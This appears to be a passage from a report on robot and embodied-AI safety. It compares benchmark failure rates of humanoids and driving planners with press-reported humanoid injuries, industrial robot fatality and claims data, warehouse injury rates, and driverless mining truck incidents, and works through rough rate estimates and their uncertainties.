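Humanoid robots walk more reliably than they handle objects. In *STEP* (2026), a humanoid completed 98 of 100 trials on stairs, a platform, a gap and stepping stones, some of them backward. With that many trials, the true failure rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%. Longer routes give more chances to fail. The robot in *RPL* (2026) completed 6 of 10 trials over a whole course. Some failures happened when a foot landed near an edge, because the robot's 21-centimeter feet had little room on 25-centimeter stones. A swinging load caused one other failure.

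Completion and falling are separate measures, because a robot can fail a trial without falling or fall and still complete it. *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* (2026) reports that a simulated humanoid completed every trial on flat ground and 94.0% of 1,650 on uneven terrain, but fell in only 2.4%. In *ReLoco* (2026), researchers disturbed a robot 20 times as it walked or ran. It resumed its motion every time, but it had fallen in four of those trials, three of them while running, and those falls would matter to a bystander.

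Getting up can also be dangerous. The Unitree G1 in *ROOF* (2026) stood up in every trial on open floor but in only 95 of 150 trials under obstacles such as boards and a table. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) found that a robot without vision sometimes made unsafe upper-body contact with its surroundings and then got back on its feet, so those trials would be counted as successes if only recoveries were measured.

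### Driving in fog, snow and unfamiliar towns

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used recorded drives to test planners, which turn camera images into a path for the car. The researchers added artificial fog, snow, brightness changes or noise to the images at the highest of five strengths. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that would have hit something, averaged over the next one, two and three seconds.

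| Planner | Clear images | Fog | Snow | Brightness | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 1.61% | 5.38% | 6.58% | 2.42% | 5.13% |
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 0.97% | 0.33% | 0.95% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.18% | 0.36% | 0.53% | 0.26% | 0.25% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0.40% | 0.20% | 0.29% |
| DistillDrive | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.44% | 0.12% | 0.31% |

Snow multiplied every planner's collision rate by three to six. Fog hardly changed UniAD's rate but more than tripled ST-P3's. DiffusionDrive had a lower collision rate in snow than ST-P3 had on clear images, so the choice of planner mattered more than the weather.

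The percentages are useful for comparing conditions, but they aren't crash rates and can't be compared with Waymo's crashes per mile. The planner never controls the car, so a bad plan has no consequences and the next plan starts from where the human driver went. Artificial snow also doesn't make the road more slippery or change how other people drive.

The recordings come from Boston and Singapore, and researchers normally train and test planners on both cities. *CityGen* (2026) proposes a stricter design, which trains a planner only on Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left, and tests it on Boston, where traffic keeps to the right.

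Accuracy can also improve while safety worsens. When Fang and colleagues tried one version of the adaptation method on UniAD under noise, UniAD's paths came closer to the human driver's, but its collision rate rose from 0.95% to 0.99%. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tested three driving systems trained in one simulated town in four other towns. The system with the lowest success rate, 5.8%, had the mildest collisions, at an average of 4.9 kilometers per hour. The other two succeeded 6.8% and 14.3% of the time but collided at about 11 kilometers per hour.

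### From a failed task to an injury

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often robots complete a task unsafely, for example by delivering a cup after hitting a cupboard. It checked simulated runs for excessive force, tilted or slipping objects, and disturbed items nearby. Fifteen models with success rates above 90% on the LIBERO benchmark broke at least one safety rule in 18% to 28% of runs. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one rule.

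Few of those violations would injure anyone. The scenes contain no people, and pushing a neighboring object by more than 5 millimeters counts as a violation. The 200-newton limit on contact force comes from an international specification for robots that work beside humans, but here it applies to contact with furniture.

Estimating injuries from task failures takes at least two more probabilities:

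harmful contacts per hour = tasks per hour × failure rate × chance that a person is within reach × chance of harmful contact

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot does 20 tasks an hour and fails at 10% of them. A person is within reach 5% of the time, and 1% of failures with someone in reach cause harmful contact. The result is

20 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.001 per hour

or one harmful contact in 1,000 hours. The next table changes one or both of the first two probabilities and keeps the rest.

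| Situation | Failure rate | Person within reach | Hours per harmful contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 10% | 5% | 1,000 |
| Workshop, after someone moves the camera | 40% | 5% | 250 |
| Crowded shop | 10% | 50% | 100 |
| Fenced cell | 10% | 0.01% | 500,000 |
| Workshop, with a person helping after every failure | 10% | 100% | 50 |

As the last row shows, the need for human help matters for safety because failures bring people to the robot, so the two probabilities aren't independent. Helpers can avoid most of this risk by stopping the robot before they reach in to free a stuck object.

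The formula also leaves out harm during successful tasks. If 0.1% of successes with a person in reach caused harmful contact, the workshop robot's 18 successes an hour would add 0.0009 harmful contacts per hour and nearly double the total. The chance of harm also depends on the machine, since a humanoid that falls over at a crowded show can hurt someone whatever task it was doing. None of the robot tests above measured how often people are within reach or how often contact harms them, so their failure rates can't be converted into injury rates.

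### What laboratories and fleets can each measure

Researchers can repeat a dangerous condition hundreds of times a day in a laboratory and find out which change caused the failure. They can also simulate snow, which Waymo's record lacks. They count every attempt, including harmless failures that no company would have to report.

Fleet records show how often each condition occurs, how other people react, and who gets hurt. They also include situations that nobody thought to test. For example, changing the lighting, the weather and the city one at a time would not reveal Waymo's fault with the hidden police officer.

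Combining records of how often a condition occurs with failure rates from tests requires both to cover the same conditions. If a warehouse operator logged how often its robots worked with a blocked camera, it could multiply that share by the failure rate from a blocked-camera test to estimate how often such failures occur in use. The estimate would still need checking against real failures, because a camera may be blocked when the lighting is also poor, and tests that change one condition at a time do not show whether the combined effect is worse than the two separate effects.

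## Humanoid robots: reported injuries without a count of hours

Laboratory researchers count failed tasks, so almost all public information about injuries from humanoids comes from news reports. According to those reports, humanoids hit and hurt at least seven people between November 2025 and October 2026, four of them children. Most had bruises or brief pain, but a five-year-old girl in Xiangyang, China, lost four teeth. Nobody has counted the hours humanoids worked in that period, so any estimate of the injury rate is uncertain by a factor of more than a hundred.

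### Eleven events from the press

| Date and place | Robot | What it was doing | Who was hurt, and how badly | Who or what controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, Tianjin | Unitree H1 | Meeting visitors at a festival | No injury reported | Unknown |
| November 12, 2025, Xiangyang | Unitree, model not named | Rehearsing a museum show | Girl of five: four teeth lost, three stitches | Remote control |
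| December 2025, China | Unitree G1 | Copying an engineer's movements | The engineer: pain from a kick to the groin | The engineer's own movements |
| February 3, 2026, Chengdu | Undisclosed, 1.6 meters tall | Walking and turning in a mall | Elderly spectator: bruising | Preset path |
| March 21, 2026, Shaanxi | Probably a Unitree G1 | Dancing | Boy: blow to the face | Script |
| March 2026, Linyi | Not named | Martial arts on a mall stage | Boy: injured, severity not reported | Script |
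| March 2026, Macau | Similar to a Unitree | Advertising a tutoring center | Woman in her seventies: no contact, but a hospital stay after a fright | Employee of the center |
| June 1, 2026, Urumqi, Xinjiang | Unitree G1 | Martial arts at an amusement park | Boy: kick to the stomach, not serious | Script or remote control |
| Reported September 17, 2026, China | Not named | Demonstration | Its developer: kicked but unhurt | Unclear |
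| Reported September 2026, Saratov, Russia | "Syoma" | Greeting customers in a shop | No injury reported | Unclear |
| October 8, 2026, Medellín, Colombia | Reportedly a Unitree G1 | Dancing on a live stream | Streamer: hit on the head and knocked down, not serious | Apparently a script |

Unitree Robotics appears often in this table, but that isn't evidence that its robots are more dangerous than others. It is one of the biggest sellers, and in August 2026 it became the first humanoid maker to list on China's domestic stock market, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). Comparing makers would require knowing how many hours each company's robots worked in front of the public.

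There is no good evidence that any of these robots chose to hit someone. The show robots mostly replayed fixed routines, and people controlled several of the others. The hardest case is Saratov, where a customer pushed the robot and it then came toward him making kicking movements. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) notes that a program, a contact sensor or a remote operator could each explain this. These injuries are therefore weak evidence about the AI models that failed so often in laboratory tests, because those models determine how to carry out a task themselves.

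The Tianjin row is the weakest in the table because its account comes from OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee*, a machine-written summary that attributes the incident to a programming or sensor error. The kick to the engineer is better documented. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* is also machine-written, but it lists more than a dozen press reports from the last days of December 2025. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) dates what seems to be the same kick to early 2026, so anyone merging news archives could easily count it twice.

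Reports also differ on what happened. 世界新聞網's *宇樹機器人在陝西表演暴走 搧男童一巴掌後繼續跳舞*, from the Chinese-language World Journal, reports that the Chengdu robot kicked an elderly spectator to the ground. 星岛头条's *机械人成都商场表演酿意外 与老人相碰双双倒地* (2026), published by Sing Tao in Hong Kong two days after the event, reports that the robot left its path and moved toward the crowd. The spectator backed away but was blocked by the people behind and collided with the robot. The business that ran the show denied any fault in the program. Sing Tao's account is probably the better one because it is earlier and more detailed.

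For the Shaanxi incident, NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026) describes a cordoned-off area, while the World Journal reports no guard rails. Both could be right if the cordon was only tape. For the Urumqi incident, NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) and The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026) both rely on Shanghai Daily for the boy's condition, so they count as one source on that point. The date comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports.

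The robot in Medellín may not have been a G1. *Человекоподобный робот за $100 000 ударил человека, разбил стекло* (2026) identifies it as a G1 but puts its price above $100,000, while a G1 starts at around $13,500. The streamer called it T800. The model matters because a larger machine would hit harder.

Events that somebody filmed are also more likely to make the news. In Macau the robot touched nobody, but a video of the argument went viral and the police later confirmed the details, according to Sol's *Robô humanoide atinge menina no rosto na China* (2026). Less dramatic contacts seem to go unreported. In 胡's *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026), a former robot rental worker told the business news service Yicai that colleagues' robots had bumped into children during shows. None of those bumps can be matched to a case in the table.

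### The girl in Xiangyang and the makers' statement

The worst known injury was to a five-year-old girl whose kindergarten class was visiting the Xiangyang Science and Technology Museum. 第一财经's *5岁女童被机器人踢掉4颗牙、面部缝3针，家属索赔15万元* (2026) gives the account of her mother, who has watched the surveillance video several times. The children were standing around the robot while a staff member steered it closer. The robot took two more steps forward, raised a leg and spun, and its foot hit the girl's upper lip.

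A robot kicked a five-year-old girl, knocking out one front tooth immediately, and she later lost three more. She may need laser treatment every six months for about three years, followed by surgery on the scar, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026). The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot incorrectly.

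The show had not yet opened to the public. *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (羊城晚报 [Yangcheng Evening News], 2026) reports that staff were still rehearsing it when the class came. The contractor that ran the show settled with the family in late August 2026, and the museum still puts on robot performances.

In July 2026, eight months after the injury, makers of humanoids told The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. Whether the girl's injury contradicts them depends partly on what "seriously" means. If a driverless car had hurt her on a US street, her hospital treatment would have been enough for a five-day report. It would not have been enough for a severe injury report at a US workplace, which requires a hospital admission, and the press reports don't mention one. But in ordinary language, four lost teeth and a facial scar that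 may need years of treatment are a serious injury to a five-year-old.

The makers may still have been telling the truth about what they knew. The case drew wide attention only in August 2026, and the robot belonged to a show run by a museum contractor with no general duty to report accidents to Unitree. The report doesn't name the makers behind the statement. A manufacturer that learns of injuries mainly from viral videos can miss many of them, so the statement is very weak evidence of safety.

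### Falling when the power goes off

A factory robot arm usually stops safely when someone cuts its power, because brakes hold its joints and bolts hold its base. A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so an emergency stop that cuts their power makes it fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button.

The danger grows with mass. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds, and Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, warns in Mint that such a robot "can fall over and crush you". The energy released in a fall is

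energy = mass × 9.8 × drop of the center of mass

If a 35-kilogram robot like the G1 falls and its center of mass drops 0.6 meters, it lands with about 206 joules of energy. A 90-kilogram robot whose center of mass drops 0.9 meters lands with about 794 joules, nearly four times as much. So far, bystanders have mostly encountered the smaller robots.

An alternative is to keep the motors on until the robot has knelt or sat down, but this takes longer and relies on the same motors and battery that may be failing. Neura Robotics, a German company, says its 176-pound robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. That should shrink the area in which the robot can hit someone. Dexmate, a Californian company, avoids most of the problem by mounting the arms on a wheeled base with the battery at the bottom.

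Humanoid robots fall in public often enough to matter. On January 31, 2026, IRON, a humanoid made by the Chinese carmaker XPeng, fell on its front at its first public demonstration and could not get up. *'넘어지고 부딪히고' 中휴머노이드 로봇, 시연 무대서 '망신살'* (방) reports XPeng's reply that the robot had walked normally several times and fallen only once. One fall in several walks is acceptable in a research project but a poor record for a heavy machine in a crowd.

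### Kicks that nobody can interrupt

A show robot usually replays recorded movements while its software makes small corrections for balance. Unless the maker or operator adds a separate check for people, the robot will kick even if a child has walked into range.

In Linyi, staff had put up a cordon and repeatedly told people to keep back, but children climbed over it to touch the robots. One robot's leg hit a boy during a martial arts routine. The rental company said that once its robots received a command, they could not stop the routine in time. The Shaanxi robot kept moving for more than ten seconds after it hit a boy, even though staff had grabbed it. In September, a kick knocked the remote control out of the developer's hand.

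A simple formula gives the distance that spectators need:

safe distance = walking speed × time to stop + reach of the limb

A hypothetical robot that moves at 1 meter per second, takes 2 seconds to stop and has a reach of 0.7 meters needs 2.7 meters of clear floor, or 10.7 meters if staff need 10 seconds to stop it. Tape placed just beyond the robot's foot is therefore of little use when the routine includes steps, as it did in Xiangyang.

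Robots can also keep moving after they trip or fall. At a school sports day in Xinjiang in May 2026, a robot tripped and then began kicking at the performers around it, according to NDTV. The Medellín robot broke a glass display case, fell over and kept twitching on the floor.

Zhou Di, a senior engineer interviewed by Yicai, argues that organizers can't rely on the robot to notice danger, because a crowd easily blocks its sensors and it can't reliably avoid people while moving fast. He wants solid barriers for kicks and arm swings, limits on torque and range of movement, and a stop button within reach. Many shows leave torque and range unrestricted because large movements look better.

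This takes trained staff, not advanced AI, and operators in China need no license. The former rental worker said a quick learner can master the controls in an hour or two. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (中国新闻周刊 [China Newsweek], 2026) quotes an amusement park manager who keeps four trained operators and clears the area before large movements. He said such precautions depend entirely on each operator's self-discipline.

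### The lawsuit against Figure AI

On November 21, 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company for wrongful dismissal in a federal court in California. He alleges that he warned executives that its robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). According to Newsio, he says the company fired him in September 2025, days after his most direct and best-documented safety complaints.

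Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were false. The case does not appear to have produced a public ruling or settlement, so the claims remain allegations.

Even if the court accepts the claim about force, the count of injuries would not change, and many ordinary machines can break a skull. But the case is relevant to how much to trust companies' assurances, because their own safety staff may be the only people who see such test results.

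### Why there is no rate, and how far an estimate can go

After a car crash in China, the police formally determine who was responsible. According to a lawyer interviewed by Yicai, no comparable authority investigates robot injuries. Insurers sell liability cover for robots, but they have almost no past claims on which to base prices, and makers may not want to share their data. The robots' operating hours are also spread across many companies. China had 153,000 companies connected with robot rental in April 2026, and most presumably keep no public log of hours.

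A rough estimate is still possible for the twelve months from November 2025 through October 2026:

injuries per million hours = reported injuries × 1,000,000 / (robots in service × hours per robot)

It depends on these assumptions:

- The count is seven, which includes every person in the table whom a robot hurt or knocked down. The frightened woman in Macau and the unhurt developer don't count.
- The fleet starts from analysts' figure of about 15,000 humanoids installed worldwide in 2025, which Sol reports. The middle case treats that as the average number in service. The low case assumes that half stayed in storage, and the high case assumes four times as many because of sales in 2026.
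- Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*. The low case is two hours on 50 days a year, the middle case four hours on 125 days, and the high case eight hours on 250 days, with recharging or battery swaps.

| | Few hours | Middle | Many hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in service | 7,500 | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| Hours per robot | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
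| Total hours | 750,000 | 7.5 million | 120 million |
| Reported injuries per million hours | 9.3 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| 95% interval for chance alone | 3.7 to 19 | 0.37 to 1.9 | 0.02 to 0.12 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 160, almost entirely because of the guesses about the number of robots and their operating hours. The low end of the range is a usable bound, since the true injury rate was very probably above 0.02 per million hours unless humanoids ran for more than 120 million hours. There is no upper bound, because nobody knows how many injuries went unreported. If the press reported one in ten, the middle estimate would be 9.3 instead of 0.93.

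An average over all humanoids also obscures the difference between shows and other work. Six of the seven injuries happened at performances or rehearsals. If performances and rehearsals made up a fifth of the hours in the middle case, or 1.5 million, their rate would be 4 injuries per million hours, while the rate for everything else would be about 0.17. Nobody knows the real share, but the rate is probably higher at shows, where robots swing their limbs close to untrained people.

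### What three million hours would prove

According to an unconfirmed report, a draft limit for humanoids would allow one severe injury per million operating hours from robots falling over. None of the seven injuries clearly fits that category. The closest is the Chengdu case, where the robot and a spectator both ended up on the floor, but the spectator had only bruises. The estimated rates therefore can't be compared directly with the limit.

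The rule of three gives the number of hours that a company would need without a single such injury:

3 / n = 1 / 1,000,000
n = 3 million hours

A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would take a year and a half to reach the required 3 million hours, and a fleet of 100 would take 15 years. If one severe injury occurred during that time, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million hours.

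In the middle case above, the world's humanoids have worked 7.5 million hours with no severe tipping injury in the news. That would put the upper limit at 0.4 per million hours, which seems low enough to pass, but the limit is 4 per million hours in the low case. Both limits assume that every severe injury became public, and the Xiangyang case took nine months to attract wide attention. The hours also include many light robots, which would do less damage in a fall than the heavier ones now entering factories.

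As with failed tasks, the risk from falls depends on how often someone is within reach. If a robot falls once every 100 hours, someone is in the way in 1% of falls, and 1% of those cases cause a severe injury, the rate is one severe injury per million hours. In a crowded hall where someone is in the way in half of its falls, the same robot would cause 50 per million hours. A company could therefore run the robot behind a fence for three million hours without an injury and learn very little about the risk in the hall.

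Technical descriptions of humanoids already include an hourly figure that looks similar to an injury rate. Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, gave its robot Digit a safety controller at "performance level d". heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* gives this as a probability of dangerous failure between 0.00001% and 0.0001% per hour, or at most one failure per million hours. Engineers calculate such values mainly from the reliability of the parts and the faults that self-checks can catch. The figure covers failures of the safety function, such as a stop command that doesn't work, but not injuries that happen when the function works, such as when a robot stops on command and then falls on someone.

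### ISO 25785-1 and the shows it may not cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively keep their balance. Sethi explains that ISO's existing rules for industrial robots don't cover humanoids. Work on the new standard began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, and Mint reports that the panel expects to publish it by mid-2028. An initial draft must first pass committee review and a wider ISO vote.

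Employees of Boston Dynamics and Agility help lead the US delegation. Robot makers know best how their machines fail, but they also have an interest in requirements their products can meet.

The bigger limitation is that the standard probably wouldn't cover a dance in a shopping mall, although nearly all the known injuries happened at shows. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says that the standard, and a US technical report on the same subject, cover industrial mobile robots. It also calls such standards voluntary. Researchers have studied standards less than physical safety, which was the subject of most of the 121 studies that Sárosi (2025) reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*.

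China, where more than 85% of the 2025 installations took place, is developing its own rules. In February 2026 its industry ministry published a national system of standards for humanoids, and safety and ethics are one of its six parts, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). Six months later, the amusement park manager in China Newsweek said operators still did not know what would count as compliance. A pilot scheme in a Beijing development zone is more specific. It requires commercial robot performances to have approval, a safety officer at the show and an electronic fence to keep the robot inside its area.

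Experts quoted by China Newsweek also want accident reports to be compulsory for robots in malls, parks and schools, which would give a better count of injuries. Makers could probably supply the operating hours fairly easily, since a robot's software can record how long its motors have been running.

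## Factories, warehouses and mines

Confined sites have the longest record of robot injuries, because US factories have used industrial robots since the early 1960s. Most robots in that record are arms that repeat programmed movements, often inside a cage. They use little or no AI, so they are more useful as a comparison group than as examples of embodied AI. Driverless mining trucks are closer to robotaxis, although a central control system assigns each truck its route and reserves a stretch of road for it.

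### Deaths, severe injuries and compensation claims

In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched a federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and confirmed 41 robot-related deaths. Stationary robots were involved in 34 (83%). In at least 32 cases, the robot was moving under its own power when it struck the worker. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance. Of the 17 maintenance deaths for which the records describe the task, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

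Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which resulted in 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet.

The third count includes much less serious injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 robot-related claims in the state insurance fund, which covers about two thirds of Ohio's workers.

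| | Layne | Sanders and colleagues | Suresh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area and period | US, 1992–2017 | US, 2015–2022 | Ohio, 2001–2020 |
| What counts | Death | Injury severe enough for an OSHA report | Any claim to the state fund |
| Events | 41 | 77 | 1,076 |
| Events per year | 1.6 | 9.6 | 54 |
| Stationary robots | 83% | 70% | 87% |
| Mobile robots | 17% | 30% | 6% |

The three sources differ mainly because each requires a different severity of injury. In Ohio, 85% of the claims involved only medical care or at most a week off work, so few of those would have met OSHA's threshold. The most common injuries were cuts and bruises. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, for example from lifting parts into a machine, and in at least 19% the robot had no power. The Ohio data therefore include injuries in which the robot may not have touched anyone, such as a back strain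 from loading it.

Ohio's claims include one death in 20 years, while Layne found six in the state in 26 years. Part of the gap is probably because some large companies insure themselves and so don't appear in the state fund's files. At least 71% of the deaths in Layne's count happened at employers with more than 100 workers.

Mobile robots probably make up a larger share of the OSHA reports because those reports cover a later period, when mobile robots were more common. The OSHA count of severe accidents looks too low. Layne found nine deaths from 2013 to 2017, or 1.8 a year, so the OSHA reports include only about five severe accidents for each death. Ohio, by comparison, had one death and 76 claims for permanent disability. Some employers probably fail to report severe injuries, and some reports may not mention the robot.

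Suresh and colleagues classified 76% of the Ohio claims as involving robot arms in "collaborative" applications, in which workers share a space with the robot. That figure is easy to misread because they worked from descriptions of one to three sentences and counted jobs such as assembly, material handling and welding as collaborative. A worker who fed parts to an ordinary welding robot could therefore be in this group. The claims also go back to 2001, more than a decade before the safety standards for collaborative arms that the researchers mention. In 55% of the claims, it was unclear whether the robot had a cage. Of the other 486 claims, 69% involved a robot without one.

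The 76% figure is therefore good evidence that most claimants worked directly with the robot, but it only weakly supports the claim that robot arms designed to work beside people cause most injuries.

### A rough death rate per robot

Layne gives no count of robots in US factories but cites worldwide installations, which rose from about 50,000 a year in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. These figures give a rough estimate of US robot-years if we assume steady growth between those years, a working life for each robot and a US share of the total.

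The calculation uses only the 34 deaths involving stationary robots, because the installation figures cover industrial robots and probably exclude most driverless forklifts. The working lives and US shares in the table are assumptions.

| | Few robots | Middle | Many robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working life | 8 years | 12 years | 15 years |
| US share of the world's robots | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| US robot-years, 1992–2017 | 1.2 million | 3.2 million | 7.2 million |
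| Deaths per million robot-years | 28 | 11 | 4.7 |
| 95% interval for chance alone | 20 to 40 | 7.4 to 15 | 3.3 to 6.6 |

In the middle case, a factory with 1,000 robots would have a death about once in 94 years. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because Layne believes the word search missed some deaths. The highest estimate is six times the lowest. The humanoid injury estimates differ by a factor of 160, but the two sets can't be compared directly because one counts deaths and the other counts any reported injury.

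The death rate per robot has probably fallen. Layne found 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. If the number of US robots grew as fast as the world's, robot-years tripled between the two periods and the rate fell by about 60%. The actual fall was probably smaller, because much of the later growth was in Asia.

In Ohio, the number of robot-related claims fell by 51% from 2001 to 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards contributed. That is plausible, but they had no count of robots or working hours. Fewer manufacturing jobs or a general decline in claims could also explain part of the fall. Many plants also closed for a time in 2020 because of the pandemic.

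An average over all of a robot's working hours also hides when the danger occurs. Suppose that maintenance takes up 1% of the hours. With 24 deaths during maintenance and 17 at other times, the risk per hour during maintenance would be

(24 / 1) / (17 / 99) ≈ 140

times the risk during the rest. If maintenance took 5% of the hours, the ratio would still be about 27. Layne's maintenance count is a minimum, because some descriptions leave out what the worker was doing.

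In 2021, a robot at Tesla's factory in Austin pinned an engineer against a surface until a colleague pressed an emergency stop, according to *A Tesla factory robot reportedly attacked a worker and left them bleeding* (Ivanova, 2023). The engineer was working on three robots without realizing that only two were off. The word "attacked" in the title is misleading, because the third robot apparently just continued its normal movements.

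Standard safety practice is to disconnect the power and lock the switch before anyone enters a robot's cell. Layne considers this step, combined with guarding the cell, the most effective way to prevent accidents with traditional robots. The step takes time, so a worker who only wants to free a stuck part may be tempted to skip it.

### Warehouses and the pace of work

Warehouse robots can contribute to injuries without touching anyone. In many Amazon warehouses, they bring goods to employees who pick out the items, so the employees walk less but may have to pick much faster. The news organization Reveal found that injury rates were higher at Amazon's more automated warehouses. It blamed production quotas, which in some cases had quadrupled because the robots were so fast.

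According to Ivanova, Amazon said that Reveal's report was misleading and several years old, and that Amazon's sites with robots had lower injury rates in 2022 than those without. Both findings could be right, because they cover different years and Amazon may have changed the work in between. They may also count different injuries.

A Washington Post analysis found that Amazon's overall injury rate was more than double Walmart's. Amazon replied that its rate was about average for warehousing and that injuries causing time off work had fallen 69% since 2019. Neither claim is good evidence about robot safety, because the companies also differ in their goods, shifts and quotas. A US Senate committee was investigating Amazon's injury rates in December 2023.

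The effect of pace is easy to calculate:

injuries per hour = items per hour × injuries per item

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker without robots picks 100 items an hour and one injury occurs for every 2 million items. That makes 10 injuries per 200,000 hours, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. With robots, the worker picks 300 items an hour, and less walking cuts the risk to one injury per 4 million items. The injury rate then rises to 15 per 200,000 hours.

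The company could truthfully report that robots had halved injuries per item, even though its employees were getting hurt 50% more often per hour. The hourly rate matters more for employees. At the original pace of 100 items an hour, there would have been only five injuries, so the increase comes from the quota, not the robots themselves.

The best evidence would be injury rates at the same warehouses before and after they got robots, together with the picking rates. Comparing different sites in a single year is less reliable, because Amazon may put robots in newer or busier buildings. A search for accidents in which a robot struck someone would miss nearly all injuries caused by the pace of work.

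### One mine with two very different results

Mines publish better exposure data than warehouses because they record how long each truck runs. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, studied one mine in Western Australia while it replaced its human-driven trucks with driverless ones. They found that from the 2014 to the 2018 financial year, human-driven trucks had 566 incidents, or 968 per million hours, and driverless trucks had 432, or 866 per million hours.

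The driverless rate is 11% lower, but chance could explain the difference. Even assuming the incidents were independent, the 95% interval from these counts runs from 21% lower to 1% higher.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023), in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, identify the site as Jimblebar, a mine owned by BHP, and report that its incident rate fell by more than 90% over the same years. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, cite the same fall as an example of the lower collision risk of driverless trucks.

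Pascoe and colleagues report both results. The 11% is the difference between the two kinds of truck, while the 90% is the fall in the whole site's incident rate from the first year to the last. The site's yearly rates were 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51 incidents per million hours, so nearly all of the fall happened in the final year.

The paper's five-year average for the site is 921, which is higher than the rate in any single year. These numbers are inconsistent, because the average must lie between the lowest and highest yearly rates, however the hours are distributed. The researchers may have used different hours for the yearly rates and the averages, or made an error. Until someone resolves this, the fall of more than 90% is weak evidence, even though both later publications repeat it.

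### How definitions hide the difference between the trucks

Comparing incidents by type is more useful. The published rates imply about 585,000 hours for trucks with drivers and 499,000 for driverless trucks, which is enough to calculate a rate for each type of incident.

| Type of incident | With driver, count | Driverless, count | With driver, per million hours | Driverless, per million hours |
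|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to a driver or technician | 136 | 3 | 233 | 6 |
| Contact with another machine | 135 | 33 | 231 | 66 |
| Breach of a rule or procedure | 176 | 32 | 301 | 64 |
| Slide or departure from the lane | 20 | 190 | 34 | 381 |
| Possible collision detected | No such category | 135 | – | 271 |
| Other | 99 | 39 | 169 | 78 |
| All | 566 | 432 | 968 | 866 |

Driverless trucks had 71% fewer contacts with other machines and 97% fewer injuries per hour than trucks with drivers. Their total incident rate is nearly as high because three quarters of their incidents were lane departures or detected collision risks. Software records these automatically, whereas a driver who briefly drifts out of a lane is unlikely to report it. The elevenfold difference in slides and lane departures is therefore probably overstated, but some of it is real, because the driverless trucks sometimes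 slid when they lost their network connection or suddenly detected an object.

Many of the injuries to drivers came from sitting in the truck, for example when an excavator dropped rocks into the tray and jolted the seat. Removing the driver prevents those injuries no matter how well the software drives. In the three cases involving driverless trucks, the injured staff were refueling, testing or repairing a truck. One technician reached into a spinning laser sensor that looked stationary.

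The count of three also leaves out a water cart driver who suffered minor injuries in a collision with a driverless truck at Jimblebar in August 2014. The researchers presumably classified that event as a contact between machines. Including this injury raises the driverless injury rate to 8 per million hours, still 97% below the other rate.

Classification can also bias counts in the other direction. Pascoe and colleagues at first searched only for health and safety incidents and missed some truck incidents they knew about. Staff had filed many of those involving driverless trucks as "financial". A mine that counts only incidents labeled as safety incidents would make its driverless trucks look safer than they are.

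Other company figures are closer to the 71% for contacts. BHP reported in 2022 that Jimblebar had 75% fewer collision incidents than its mines without driverless trucks. The mining company Rio Tinto reported 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at its driverless sites, 90% lower than the 2.76 at its other sites. Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that most of Rio Tinto's driverless sites are in Australia, so differences between countries may explain part of the gap. Rio Tinto also clearly uses a much narrower definition, because even its higher rate is about 350 times lower than Jimblebar's rate for trucks with drivers.

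Driverless trucks probably reduce collisions at mines by roughly 70% to 90%. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that operate them, and none of it has had independent checks like those IIHS did for Waymo.

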